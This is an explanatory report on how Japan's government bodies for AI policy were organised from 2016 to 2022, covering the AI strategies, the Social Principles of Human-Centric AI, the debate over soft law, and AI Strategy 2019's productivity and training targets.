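# Japan's AI policy bodies before 2023 and the origins of the AI Strategy Council

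## How expert advice on AI became government policy, 2016 to 2022

The AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) was a panel of eight outside experts that the Japanese government convened in May 2023 to advise it on generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its chair was Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended the first meeting on 11 May, according to the minutes, 内閣府's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Since 2016, earlier panels had written Japan's AI strategies and ethical principles for AI, and one of them was still in place when the new council met.

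### Ministries, panels and ministers

Three ministries did most of the government's work on AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, 総務省), which oversees telecoms, funded research on speech recognition, machine translation and the brain. The Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) handled basic research, large computers and the training of researchers. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) handled applied research, standards and commercialization. The ministries described this division of work in 2016 in slides for government reviewers, *３省連携に関連した取組状況の概要説明* (Cabinet Office, 内閣府).

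The Cabinet Office (内閣府) coordinates the ministries and drafts the strategies that cut across them, largely with staff on loan. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, blames this arrangement for the repeated rewriting of Japan's AI strategy. According to the paper, only MIC and METI had any expertise in AI within the government, and the Cabinet Office relied for its knowledge on staff who came on short postings, mostly from those two ministries. A separate office, the Cabinet Secretariat, serves the prime minister directly. Its head, the Chief Cabinet Secretary, is the government's main coordinator and spokesman.

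The terms "Society 5.0" and "soft law" appear throughout the official papers and the writing about them. Society 5.0 is the government's name for a future society that uses AI and other digital technology to meet economic and social needs. Soft law is guidance that the government publishes and expects firms to follow, without legal penalties. Ichikawa treats soft law as the constant in Japanese AI policy and thinks it can work in Japan because most businesses there accept and follow it. He also thinks it often fails to reach smaller companies and does nothing about malicious ones.

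The bodies have long, similar names, but whether each is an expert panel or a council of ministers matters more. An expert panel, made up of people such as professors and executives, can investigate and make proposals but cannot give a ministry an order. A council of ministers consists of the politicians who run the ministries, so its decisions commit their departments. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation combines the two forms. The prime minister chairs it, and its members include ministers, academics and company heads.

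### The first arrangement, 2016 to 2018

On 12 April 2016 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told a meeting of government and business leaders that Japan would set research goals for AI, and a roadmap for putting the research to industrial use, by the end of the fiscal year. He said he would create an AI Technology Strategy Council (人工知能技術戦略会議) to do this, free of the vertical divisions between ministries (*tatewari*). The council first met on 18 April.

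In December 2015 the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation had already asked for a single leader over the three ministries' AI work, and for a merger of the research sites that MEXT and METI were each setting up. On 5 April 2016, a week before Abe spoke, the government's evaluation panel asked what had become of the merger. Its members also complained that the ministries' joint agenda was all organisation and management, and that Japan lacked a strategy. The replies in the Cabinet Office's slides rely heavily on the new council. Instead of a merger, the ministries offered less than the reviewers wanted, with a convenient new site, some shared management, and closer links between laboratories that would stay separate.

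Yuichiro Anzai, an AI researcher who then headed the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public funder of academic research, chaired the council. Its members included two committee chairs from Keidanren, the big-business federation, the presidents of the universities of Tokyo and Osaka, and the heads of five national research and funding agencies. Kazuo Kyuma, a full-time member of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, served as adviser. Directors-general from the three ministries attended, and the ministries jointly ran the secretariat, according to a progress report from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *人工知能技術戦略会議の取組状況*.

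Two sub-councils did the detailed work. The one for research brought together the heads of three centres, one for each ministry:

- MIC had the brain-research centre of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology.
- MEXT had the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project at RIKEN, the national institute for basic science.
- METI had the Artificial Intelligence Research Center at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology.

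The industry body, under the two Keidanren chairs, had task forces on the roadmap, training, data and open tools, and start-ups and their financing.

In mid-2016 government reviewers questioned the council's authority. They asked who would spot overlaps and gaps between research projects, who would make trade-offs between ministries' plans for the good of the whole, and who would answer for the strategy if it failed. The reply, in slides that the Cabinet Office (内閣府) published, was that the prime minister had ordered the council's creation as a "command centre", that the research sub-council would report to it and take its instructions, and that the best overall result would come "under the chair's leadership". The reply gave the council no budget and no power to overrule a ministry, and it did not say who would answer for failure. Members had warned at the council's first meeting against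 a return to the old competition for money and researchers, and Anzai had little except persuasion to prevent it.

The council did deliver its strategy on time. The AI Technology Strategy, which 人工知能技術戦略会議 (2017) dated 31 March 2017, is at heart an industrial roadmap. The council picked its priority fields by asking how urgent the social problem was, how much the economy stood to gain and how far AI could help. That gave productivity, health and care, and mobility, with information security running across all of them. The roadmap then has three phases:

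1. Until about 2020, each field puts AI and its own data to use separately.
2. From then until somewhere between 2025 and 2030, AI and data come into general use across the boundaries between fields.
3. After that, the fields join up into what the council called an ecosystem.

The council set some bold targets, such as eliminating mobility accidents caused by human error by 2030. It warned that the dates reflected only what would be technically possible, and that law and public acceptance could take longer.

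The annexes give a provisional estimate that eleven leading universities together trained about 860 master's students and 155 doctoral students in AI each year. They also include a forecast for METI of a shortage of nearly 48,000 specialists in AI, big data and connected devices by 2020. The Strategic Council for AI Technology said almost nothing about ethics, intellectual property or personal data, because the government had given those subjects to other forums. Where the strategy needed a change in the rules, the council undertook only to pass information to the bodies responsible.

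The roadmap covered hospitals, farms and roads, so it also needed the ministries responsible for them. The health, agriculture and transport ministries had taken part from early on, and in November 2017 the government brought them into the secretariat, together with the Cabinet Office. From December, the heads of five more research institutes joined the council, including those of the National Cancer Center and the agricultural research organisation (内閣府, *人工知能技術戦略会議について*, 2017). The council now had fourteen members besides the chair and the adviser, and covered the whole path from basic research to use.

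内閣府's *第７回 人工知能技術戦略会議 議事録* (2018) records the council's seventh meeting, on 26 June 2018, where officials presented a draft implementation plan covering seven ministries and offices. The secretariat admitted that it had matched the ministries' existing measures to the strategy's goals without properly checking that the measures would achieve them. Kenichiro Yamanishi of Keidanren said the plan still looked like a compilation of what each ministry was doing anyway. Kyuma, who by then ran the agricultural research organisation, said there was no working system for dividing roles among the institutes and checking on progress. Anzai replied impatiently that the ministries ought to have been working together already and that much of the discussion was going round in circles.

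Ichikawa judged that execution of the first strategy went "somewhat astray" because government frameworks were inconsistent. That judgment fits these minutes well, since the reviewers foresaw the problem in 2016.

### Ministers take the decisions, from July 2018

Eleven days before that meeting, on 15 June 2018, the Cabinet had adopted an Integrated Innovation Strategy for science and technology as a whole. The worry was again *tatewari*, this time among the several high-level headquarters Japan now had for different branches of innovation. Nobody coordinated them, so the Cabinet's remedy was a new body centred on the Chief Cabinet Secretary.

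On 25 July, Abe created the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議), or Promotion Council for short. The founding decision, 内閣府's *統合イノベーション戦略推進会議の設置について* (2018), makes the Chief Cabinet Secretary chair and the minister for science and technology policy deputy. The ministers for IT, health and medical strategy, intellectual property, space and the oceans are vice-chairs, and every other minister is a member. The Promotion Council was to coordinate the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation with the headquarters for those same five fields and a smaller council on geospatial data. AI had no headquarters of its own on this list and was included as a subject that concerned all of them.

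The Promotion Council first met on 27 July 2018, for twelve minutes. According to 内閣府's *第１回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事録* (2018), the ministers heard a presentation from Hiroto Izumi, a special adviser to the prime minister, and approved two supporting bodies without objection. Finance Minister Taro Aso also complained that a top-tier scientific paper cost Japan $6 million in research money, compared with $3.4 million in Germany. Later meetings were also short, lasting 18 minutes that September and 27 minutes the following March. Ministers can hardly have worked through a strategy line by line in that time, so the real drafting and bargaining must have happened at lower levels.

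One of the two bodies was a team of senior officials. The plan that the ministers approved, 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議's *「イノベーション政策強化推進チーム」の設置について（案）* (2018), put a special adviser to the prime minister in charge and gave seats to the secretariats of the various headquarters and to nearly every ministry. One of those seats went to a deputy head of the Finance Ministry's Budget Bureau. The 2016 council had no members from the Finance Ministry, and including one on the team was probably the most practical answer anyone gave to the reviewers' question about authority. The team could form task forces on single subjects, including AI.

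The other body was a framework for setting up expert panels, one for each topic, under a rule of the same day, 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議's *「イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議」の設置について* (2018). The Chief Cabinet Secretary, as chair of the Promotion Council, chooses the topics and each panel's members and chair. Panels meet in private unless their chair decides otherwise. The chair publishes minutes or another account of the discussion, but may withhold part or all of it.

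This was less open than the practice of the AI Technology Strategy Council, which had held its June 2018 meeting in public and released a near-verbatim record that named the speaker of every remark. That is the only reason anyone can know what Yamanishi or Anzai said. The published accounts of the later AI panels are much less detailed.

AI Strategy 2019 shows how a proposal moved through the new system. On 29 March 2019 Anzai attended the Promotion Council as chair of its AI panel, and the agenda in 内閣府's *第４回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2019) included the experts' proposal for an AI strategy. On 18 April the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, chaired by Abe, took up the part on education and training, as 内閣府's *第４３回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議 議事要旨* (2019) records. According to 内閣府's *「ＡＩ戦略２０１９」フォローアップ（案）* (2020), the Promotion Council adopted the strategy on 11 June, and the Cabinet approved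 that year's Integrated Innovation Strategy on 21 June, less than three months after the experts' proposal. The Integrated Innovation Strategy ranked AI with biotechnology and quantum technology as a foundation for all other research.

### The AI panels under the Promotion Council

The AI panel that Anzai represented in March 2019 was the AI Strategy Expert Meeting (イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議「AI戦略」). Its exact starting date is unclear, but it cannot have begun before the rule of 27 July 2018, and by 29 March 2019 it had a chair and a finished proposal. A chart from July 2018, 内閣府's *統合イノベーション戦略推進会議について* (2018), already gives AI as the example topic for such a panel.

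From mid-2019 the panel also appears under a different name, the AI Strategy Implementation Council (AI戦略実行会議). AI Strategy 2019 called for a system built around this council, in a passage that 内閣府's *「AIステアリングコミッティー」について* (2019) quotes. The minutes for 14 September 2021, 内閣府's *第８回 イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議「ＡＩ戦略」（AI戦略実行会議）議事要旨* (2021), give both names in the heading, with the newer one in brackets after the older, and count the meeting as the eighth. It is unclear whether the government formally decided to rename the panel or the shorter title simply came into use.

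By September 2021 the panel had only three members: Anzai; Hiroaki Kitano, who ran Sony's computer science laboratory; and Atsushi Shinjo, a professor at Keio University. It is unclear whether anyone else sat on it in 2018 and 2019. The panel worked partly through groups it set up beneath it. One was the AI Steering Committee, created in October 2019 to strengthen and reform the three ministries' research centres and build a wider network of universities and institutes around them. The 2016 research sub-council had been given much the same job, with the same centres.

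The second group was the New AI Strategy Study Council (新AI戦略検討会議). The eighth meeting of the parent panel existed only to approve it, and the three members did not even gather for that, since officials circulated the papers instead. The founding decision, ＡＩ戦略実行会議's *「新ＡＩ戦略検討会議」の開催について* (2021), puts the Study Council under the Implementation Council, so it did not replace it. Its task was to think through a new strategy that would get AI into wider use, at a time when other countries were moving faster. Kitano took the chair. The other members were:

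- Kazuto Ataka, a Keio professor and chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan
- Kazuhiro Obara, a futurist
- Shiho Moriai, head of cybersecurity research at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology
- Noriko Rzonca, a digital executive at the energy company Cosmo

No member of the 新ＡＩ戦略検討会議 represented a ministry, a university president's office or Keidanren. Officials from nine ministries and agencies attended the first session, on 26 October 2021, to answer the members' questions. The discussion was pessimistic. One member said that catching up with the leading countries in three years and passing them in five would be extremely difficult by any normal reckoning. Another thought the existing strategy's priority fields were far too broad, and wanted Japan to work out where it could still win and put its resources there. 内閣府's *令和3年度 第1回 新ＡＩ戦略検討会議 議事要旨* (2021) attributes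 hardly any of these remarks to a named person, so it is not possible to tell who argued for what. The meetings led to AI Strategy 2022, published in April of that year.

The table compares the bodies, including the panel on social principles that the AI Technology Strategy Council set up in spring 2018. That panel began the work on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.

| Body | Start | Chair | Main output to 2022 |
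|---|---|---|---|
| AI Technology Strategy Council | First met 18 April 2016 | Yuichiro Anzai | AI Technology Strategy, March 2017 |
| Panel on social principles | First met 8 May 2018 | Osamu Sudoh | Social Principles, March 2019 |
| Promotion Council (ministers) | 25 July 2018 | Chief Cabinet Secretary | Adopted the Social Principles and the AI strategies from 2019 |
| AI Strategy Expert Meeting, also called the AI Strategy Implementation Council | Between 27 July 2018 and 29 March 2019 | Yuichiro Anzai | Experts' proposal for AI Strategy 2019 |
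| New AI Strategy Study Council | 14 September 2021 | Hiroaki Kitano | Groundwork for AI Strategy 2022 |

It is unclear how the first of these bodies ended or how the fourth began. The founding papers of July 2018 contain no provision closing the AI Technology Strategy Council or transferring its work. Ichikawa treats the later panel as a new body that followed the troubles of the first, and in practice it was, although Anzai chaired both.

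The same few people also served on other panels. Kitano was vice-chair of the panel on social principles before he took over the Study Council. The ministries also kept running their own AI panels. A member list for MIC's panel lists Anzai as an adviser and Yutaka Matsuo as an ordinary member (総務省, 2019).

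## The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (人間中心のAI社会原則) are a short, non-binding statement of how Japan should change to use AI well and which harms it should avoid in the process. The Promotion Council adopted them on 29 March 2019, according to 上河辺's survey for the Japanese digital-policy foundation JIPDEC, *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*. The 2017 AI strategy had left ethics to other forums, of which there were many by 2018.

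### From first draft to adoption

MIC had moved first. Its minister proposed eight draft principles for AI developers at a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016. By July 2017 MIC's panel had turned these into draft guidelines with nine principles: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the researchers' association, had issued its own ethical guidelines in February 2017, and in early 2018 Keidanren started work on principles for companies that use AI. None of this work yet represented the view of the government as a whole.

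The AI Technology Strategy Council set up a review council (検討会議) to fill that gap. It first met on 8 May 2018 (内閣府, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録*, 2018). Anzai had chosen Osamu Sudoh to chair it. Sudoh was a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo and also chaired MIC's panel. He chose Hiroaki Kitano as his deputy. The review council's deadline was March 2019, because Japan would host the G20 that year and wanted something to present there. Hiroto Izumi, the prime minister's adviser, told members that Japanese society was slow and could not make decisions, and asked them to hurry.

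Much of that first session was about Japan's weak competitive position in AI. Kitano compared it to being five goals down in an away match, and both he and Yutaka Matsuo thought principles pointless unless Japanese industry won. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, answered that a text meant for the whole world should not discuss whether Japan wins or loses. Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, said nobody abroad would listen to principles that Japan proposed for its own advantage, so the principles had to sound high-minded while also helping Japan.

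The review council held eight sessions, the last on 13 December 2018. *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision of "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI"* (Maruyama, 2023) applies quantitative text analysis to the minutes of all eight, following the development of the principles through the topics of each session. (The author is M. Maruyama, not the council member Hiroshi Maruyama.) The method suits a long record with many speakers, but the sample ends before the public comments and the redrafting that followed, when members made some of their most revealing choices.

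The Cabinet Office (内閣府) invited comments on the draft from 15 January to 14 February 2019 and received 115. Eight individuals sent 23 and ten organisations sent the other 92, so most of the comments came from business. On 15 February, the AI Strategy Expert Meeting replaced the review council with a Social Principles Council (人間中心のAI社会原則会議). According to minutes published by the Cabinet Office, an official told the new council on 28 February that the change was made because the government wanted the principles to be its single agreed position, which meant the proposal had to go to the ministers on the Promotion Council.

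Under the founding rules, printed as an appendix to the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, meetings were public unless the chair decided otherwise. Kitano ran the public meeting of 28 February in Sudoh's absence and called it the last for the time being. Members left the unsettled wording to the chair and vice-chair and sent further comments by e-mail until about 7 March. The text was then to go to Anzai's panel in mid-March and on to the ministers. Kitano already called that panel the AI Strategy Implementation Council, some months before AI Strategy 2019 used the name.

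The new council had 25 members. Ten came from companies, including Sony's computer science laboratory, Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data, an insurer and several smaller firms. Kazuto Ataka divided his time between Yahoo Japan and Keio, and Matsuo sat as chairman of the Japan Deep Learning Association. Six more worked at universities and four at national research institutes. Ohya and Susumu Hirano, a specialist in product liability at Chuo University, were legal scholars, and Shinnosuke Fukuoka was a partner in a large law firm. The Japan Medical Association had one seat. The last member, Noriko Kondo, ran a volunteer group that helps older people with technology. No member represented a trade union or a general consumer organisation.

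### Values, vision and principles

The council begins with three values. Under *dignity*, people should use AI as a tool, without depending on it too heavily or letting anyone use it to control human behaviour for the sake of efficiency. Under *diversity and inclusion*, people of different backgrounds should be able to pursue their own well-being. Under *sustainability*, AI should help create new businesses, narrow social gaps and address environmental problems.

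Next comes a vision, the "AI-Ready Society", meaning a society that has already made the changes it needs to benefit from AI. Kitano had described Keidanren's work in much the same terms in May 2018, and Ataka had wanted to offer the world an "AI-Ready planet". The council names five areas of change and, after a comment from Intel, calls them equally important:

- **Human potential.** People should know what AI does well and badly, and recognise bias that comes from statistics, from social conditions or from malicious users.
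- **Social systems.** Health care, finance, transport and the like need designs that can adapt and exchange data.
- **Industrial structures.** The council wants flexible work, fair competition and investment in start-ups.
- **Innovation systems.** Universities, companies and the public should be able to do research together, with data that is both usable and secure.
- **Governance.** All of these groups, including people who find it hard to make themselves heard, should help to identify problems and settle the rules.

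The seven principles follow. The council is often vague about who must act, and frequently writes only "society" or "we".

| Principle | What the council asks for | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | No infringement of constitutional or international human rights; people decide for themselves how to use AI | Everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI |
| Education and literacy | Basic AI, mathematics and data science for all, with retraining for adults and the elderly | Policymakers, managers and schools, with help from firms and citizens |
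| Privacy protection | Protection that matches the sensitivity of the data; a real say for individuals over their own data | Anyone using personal data, including the government |
| Security | Research on risks, cybersecurity, no dependence on one or a few kinds of AI | Society at large |
| Fair competition | No unfair data collection by a dominant country or company; no unfair concentration of wealth and influence | Society at large, with dominant countries and companies in view |
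| Fairness, accountability and transparency | No unjustified discrimination; explanations suited to the case; opportunities for dialogue | Not stated; in practice, those who design and run AI systems |
| Innovation | Cooperation across borders and sectors, shared data and computing power, regulatory reform | Universities, research institutes and companies; the government for regulatory reform |

At the February meeting, officials compared the draft with the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group was writing at the same time and found the contents broadly similar. The EU draft had nothing on fair competition or innovation, and the officials suggested that Japan could present those two as its own. They also thought Japan could learn from the EU's checklist for putting its principles into practice, but the final Japanese text has no checklist.

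The members deliberately departed from the EU's position on human intervention. JEITA, the electronics industry association, had asked that people be able to step in to limit excessive automation. Officials drafted a line to that effect and mentioned the European idea of something like a stop button, but the members removed the line. Hori pointed to research on avoiding aircraft collisions, where AI mostly does better than people. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the RIKEN research institute thought Europeans still saw AI as a tool under complete human control, while the Japanese were inclined to work alongside it. Kitano argued that once a system's quality is assured, insisting on human involvement means accepting worse results and eventually deaths.

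### Two levels of rules

All seven principles belong to the upper of two levels. The council addressed them to society, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies". The lower level, the R&D and Utilization Principles, consists of two short paragraphs in which the council asked developers and operators of AI to write their own rules in line with the values and principles above, and to follow them. It also hoped for a quick international consensus on such rules "in a non-regulatory, non-binding framework".

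As its contribution, Keidanren published an AI strategy for companies on 19 February 2019, with five principles and a five-level scale of readiness. Firms at the lowest level do not understand AI and leave their systems entirely to contractors, while at the highest everyone understands AI and data and the business runs on data in real time. Large manufacturers also wrote rules. Hitachi's cover planning, use in society and maintenance, and seven items apply to all three, according to its journal Hitachi Hyoron. Fujitsu issued an "AI Commitment" in March 2019 and has a committee of outside experts that reports its conclusions to the board, according to the company's *AI Ethics and Governance*.

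### Why the council did not define AI

Matsuo had warned at the first session that, without a settled definition of AI, anyone who wanted to evade a rule could do so. He said the discussion could not properly start until people could answer yes or no to whether Google was AI. The deep-learning company Preferred Networks had also asked for clarity and distinguished three meanings of the term: human-like general intelligence, automation by linked information systems, and statistical machine learning.

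An early draft focused on systems that learn from data about their surroundings and change themselves. Nakagawa later recalled Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks objecting that this would exclude too much, including the Go program AlphaGo, which could improve without outside data. In the final text, the council gave two reasons for not defining AI. Existing definitions rely on vague words such as "intelligent", and AI seldom works alone because engineers normally build it into a larger system. The council therefore treats AI as "highly complex information systems in general".

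Many commenters on the draft found this definition far too broad. At the February meeting, Shinichi Urakawa, an insurance executive, proposed borrowing from the EU's definition, and Nakagawa admitted that the wording now covered everything. Kitano thought the distinction would disappear because nearly every advanced system would soon include AI. The broad wording remained. It does little harm in a statement of values, since nobody is penalized for falling within its scope, but it would not work in a statute because companies could not tell whether the law applied to them.

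### An illustration: a bank's automated loan decision

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a model trained on data about past customers to accept or refuse loan applications. The bank refuses a 58-year-old woman's application, and she asks why.

Under the sixth principle, the bank must not disadvantage her without justification because of her sex, age, nationality or similar characteristics. It should give her an appropriate explanation, which may include that it used AI, how it obtained and used the data, and how it made sure the results were sound. She should have a suitable opportunity to discuss the matter, and there should be some mechanism that gives people grounds to trust the system.

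Age may be a legitimate factor in a thirty-year loan, but the council does not say when it stops being one. The council also does not choose a measure of fairness. If the bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 10 in the first and 20 in the second would fail to repay, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 90 in the first group and 80 in the second. The second group would get fewer loans. To approve 85 in each group, the bank would have to reject five applicants in the first who would repay and lend to five in the second who would default. Either result could be called fair, so the bank would have to choose between them.

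The examples of explanation all concern the system, so the applicant may learn how it works in general but not what counted against her. She has no right to have a person review her application. Nakagawa contrasted Japan on this point with the EU, whose data protection law lets people refuse to be bound by automated profiling. There is no deadline, no regulator to complain to and no penalty. If the bank bought the model from a software firm, responsibility depends "on the nature of the problem".

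An anonymous company raised a similar case in the public comments, arguing that a system estimating loan defaults might need to be more accurate than one recommending novels. The officials replied that the protection of personal data should depend on its importance and sensitivity, which is sensible but doesn't answer the question about accuracy. Fujitsu and the software industry group BSA thought even the duty to explain was too prescriptive, and the final version makes explanations depend on the use and the situation. The bank would have to decide in its own rules how accurate its system must be and what to explain.

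### Guidance from MIC and METI

MIC's draft development guidelines were almost two years older than the Social Principles, so not all of the ministries' guidance was based on the principles. MIC wrote the draft for international discussion and described it as non-binding soft law. Its AI Utilization Guidelines of 9 August 2019 came after the principles and serve as a practical handbook for companies that provide AI services or use AI in their business.

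METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles come closest to translating the principles into company practice. METI published the first version on 9 July 2021 and version 1.1 on 28 January 2022, for developers and operators of AI systems and for firms that supply data. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, from the American research institute NBR, describes them as tools and case studies for managing risk within a company. Takuya Izumi, the METI official who led the drafting, said at a Hitachi forum in October 2021 that one reason for the guidelines was that training data can contain discrimination, which the finished system then exposes. A loan applicant could face such discrimination, and a company can only catch it by checking its own data and results.

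By then, a firm that both built and used AI might need to consult three sets of guidelines from two ministries. In a July 2022 report, MIC's panel reviewed the ministry's two sets and listed points for revision. The two ministries merged all three sets in 2024.

### The OECD and the G20

The timeline in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野, 2024), drawn up for METI, puts the Social Principles one month before the EU's ethics guidelines and two months before the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its recommendation on 22 May 2019, with five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. In June, the G20's trade and digital ministers agreed on AI principles at a meeting in Tsukuba chaired by Japan. Japan had proposed the Social Principles to the G20, but according to 上河辺, the ministers took their text from the OECD's. The G20 principles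 were also non-binding.

Any Japanese influence on the G20 text therefore came mainly through the OECD. This channel is easy to identify, because Sudoh and Hirano both sat on the OECD's expert group and briefed it on the Japanese work while it was drafting. It is much harder to show that a particular line came from Japan, because every government was drawing on the same few ideas.

*AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質* (2023) compares MIC's principles with those of other countries and finds that items that look identical, such as sustainability and preparedness for emergencies, differ in content between Japan and the rest of the world.

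### The argument over soft law

The council's two legal scholars disagreed from the first day. A leading company had once told Hirano that it could soon sell robots to help people at home but did not dare, because a single accident would damage its reputation. He wanted loose preventive measures, modelled on preventive medicine, to make the public more willing to accept AI. Yutaka Kidawara of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology had found the same fear among firms considering conversational systems, which worried that the machine might say something dreadful and provoke an outcry on Twitter. He thought clear guidelines would make it easier for them to go ahead.

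Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who worked on AI and robots at the University of Tokyo, also said that MIC's draft called for systems that people could explain, verify and control, which existing technology could not yet deliver. Nobody could have met a legal duty to build them. Hori added that some of the ministries' reports were already going out of date, and a council can revise guidance much faster than parliament can amend a statute.

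Ohya thought his colleagues were too nervous about law. Using drones as his example, he argued that when something goes wrong with an unregulated technology, a democracy reacts with very strict rules, which everyone concerned then spends years trying to loosen. He wanted light rules passed early to protect innovation from this reaction. The council never really answered his argument.

Ichikawa objected that soft law often misses small companies and does nothing about malicious ones. Fujitsu can appoint outside experts and report to its board, but a firm with twenty employees probably has nobody whose job is to read three sets of guidelines. The council did foresee deliberate misuse. Its principle on education said policymakers and managers should have the knowledge and ethics to deal with it, but that will not deter fraudsters. Kitano doubted that international principles influenced even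 the largest companies. He said Google and Amazon never mentioned the OECD and made their own rules.

Binding law still applied. When a comment led officials to add a line about data flowing across borders, Nakagawa pointed out that Japan's privacy statute did not allow this freely, and the final text calls for cross-border use only "while securing privacy and security". The soft rules were meant to cover what such statutes did not. They suited companies like those on the council, which had reputations to protect and the staff to do it, but had much less influence on anyone else.

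The council had expected to revise its principles as the technology changed. It was still meeting under Sudoh on 21 December 2022, as 内閣府's *令和 4年度 第 2回 人間中心の AI社会原則会議 議事要旨* (2022) shows. *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), from the government's Japan AI Safety Institute, still lists the principles, dated 2019, first among the country's AI principles and strategies.

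## AI Strategy 2019 and its updates

On 11 June 2019, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), a plan for putting AI to use. Most of it is a list of measures for schools, laboratories, industry and government, nearly all with a deadline and the ministries responsible. The Council's ministers began by admitting that Japan was not competitive enough in AI and had fallen behind as American and Chinese companies fought for supremacy. They also mentioned a more hopeful view, that the contest over data from farms, factories and hospitals had only just begun.

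The strategy has four objectives:

- **People.** Relative to its population, Japan should lead the world in training people for the AI era, and should attract more from abroad.
- **Industrial competitiveness.** Japan should be a front runner in applying AI to "real-world industry", such as medicine, farming, logistics and manufacturing. The council left online shopping and social networks for later study.
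- **Technology for an inclusive society.** Women, foreigners, older people and others should be able to take a full part in society, with AI designed to help them.
- **International networks.** Japan should lead in building networks for research and education, including with Southeast Asia, India, the Middle East and Africa.

The second objective came from a worry about industrial profits moving to service platforms, when Japanese firms' strength was in physical products. A firm that only kept making good machines might see them become terminals for another company's platform.

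### The productivity arithmetic

The council suggested labour productivity, the value that an hour's work produces, as a measure of competitiveness. Japan's was $47.5 in 2017, adjusted for purchasing power. The council calculated that Japan would need nominal growth of more than 6% a year to match the United States, Germany and France in about ten years.

At exactly 6% a year, $47.5 grows to 47.5 × 1.06¹⁰, or about $85.1, after ten years, well above the 2017 level of any of the other three countries. Japan would pass the French figure after about six years and the American one after about seven. The Japanese text of the 2021 update, 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議's *ＡＩ戦略 2021* (2021), explains this discrepancy. Japan was to match the level that the other countries would have reached "at that point" (その時点の), so the target changes as their levels change.

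| Country | Productivity per hour, 2017 | Growth Japan needs to reach that fixed level in ten years | Growth that would take the country itself to $85.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $72.0 | 4.2% a year | 1.7% a year |
| Germany | $69.8 | 3.9% a year | 2.0% a year |
| France | $67.8 | 3.6% a year | 2.3% a year |

The 6% therefore implies growth of roughly 2% a year elsewhere, which is reasonable. Nominal growth includes inflation, but inflation in Japan alone would not close the gap because the purchasing-power adjustment cancels it out.

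The council concluded that Japan needed a very bold change in its industrial structure. It said that other policies would have to contribute too. It did not estimate how much of the 6% should come from AI, so nobody could later use the figure to judge whether the AI measures had worked.

### How many people to train

The education targets are the most concrete part of the strategy. The council wanted to reach them by 2025 and explained in footnotes where most of the numbers came from.

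| Tier | Group | People per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | High school graduates | 1 million | All of them |
| Literacy | University and technical college graduates | 500,000 | All of them |
| Literacy | Working adults | 1 million | A quarter of the 60 million workforce over ten years, less 5 million new graduates |
| Applied | University and technical college graduates | 250,000 | About 160,000 in science and medicine, plus some 30% of the 370,000 in the humanities and social sciences |
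| Applied | People able to solve regional problems with AI | 1 million | None given |
| Expert | Specialists, about 100 of them top class | 2,000 | Japan's roughly 6,000 large companies and 500 industries |

The expert target amounts to one new specialist per large company every three years. It is a guess at how many specialists employers might hire, and the council did not claim to have measured demand.

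MEXT was responsible for most of the strategy's education measures, often with METI. A new computing course, Information Study I, was to become compulsory in high schools in fiscal year 2022 (Japan's fiscal years begin in April). The two ministries were to bring at least one person with computing expertise into every high school by fiscal 2024. They would also certify good university courses, at literacy level from fiscal 2020 and at applied level from fiscal 2021.

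It was also unclear who would teach all these people. In April 2020 the Japan Association of New Economy, a lobby for internet and technology companies, published *AI実装に向けた政策提言* (Policy Proposals for AI Implementation). The document cited a newspaper estimate that only about 100 university teachers in Japan could train AI specialists, and put the number of students majoring in computer science at about 15,000. With so few teachers, the 250,000 people at the applied level would have to rely heavily on standard materials and online courses, both of which the strategy provides for.

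### Laboratories, priority sectors and the state

The council wanted to build a research network around the ministries' three AI centres, which had done little joint work. Each centre would keep to its own speciality, and METI's institute would run the network's office. Because Japan could no longer do all the research alone, the council wanted to use English to recruit for the programmes and manage them.

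AI Strategy 2019 set five priority sectors: health and care, agriculture, infrastructure and disaster prevention, transport and logistics, and smart cities. It based this choice on social need. Japan was ageing before other countries, its farmers were very old, its bridges and tunnels were wearing out, and it had too few people to maintain them.

The table gives some of the measures. CSTI is the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation.

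| Area | Measure | Deadline | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Network linking the AI centres with universities and institutes | FY2019 | CSTI and six ministries |
| Research | Invitations to about 100 top AI researchers a year | FY2020 | MIC, MEXT, METI |
| Health | AI for early detection of disease | FY2024 | MEXT, health ministry |
| Agriculture | Diagnosis of pests from images | FY2022 | Agriculture ministry, government IT office |
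| Infrastructure | New technology such as AI in use by 20% of facility managers, then by all | 2020, 2030 | Transport ministry |
| Transport | Autonomous ships | FY2025 | Transport ministry |
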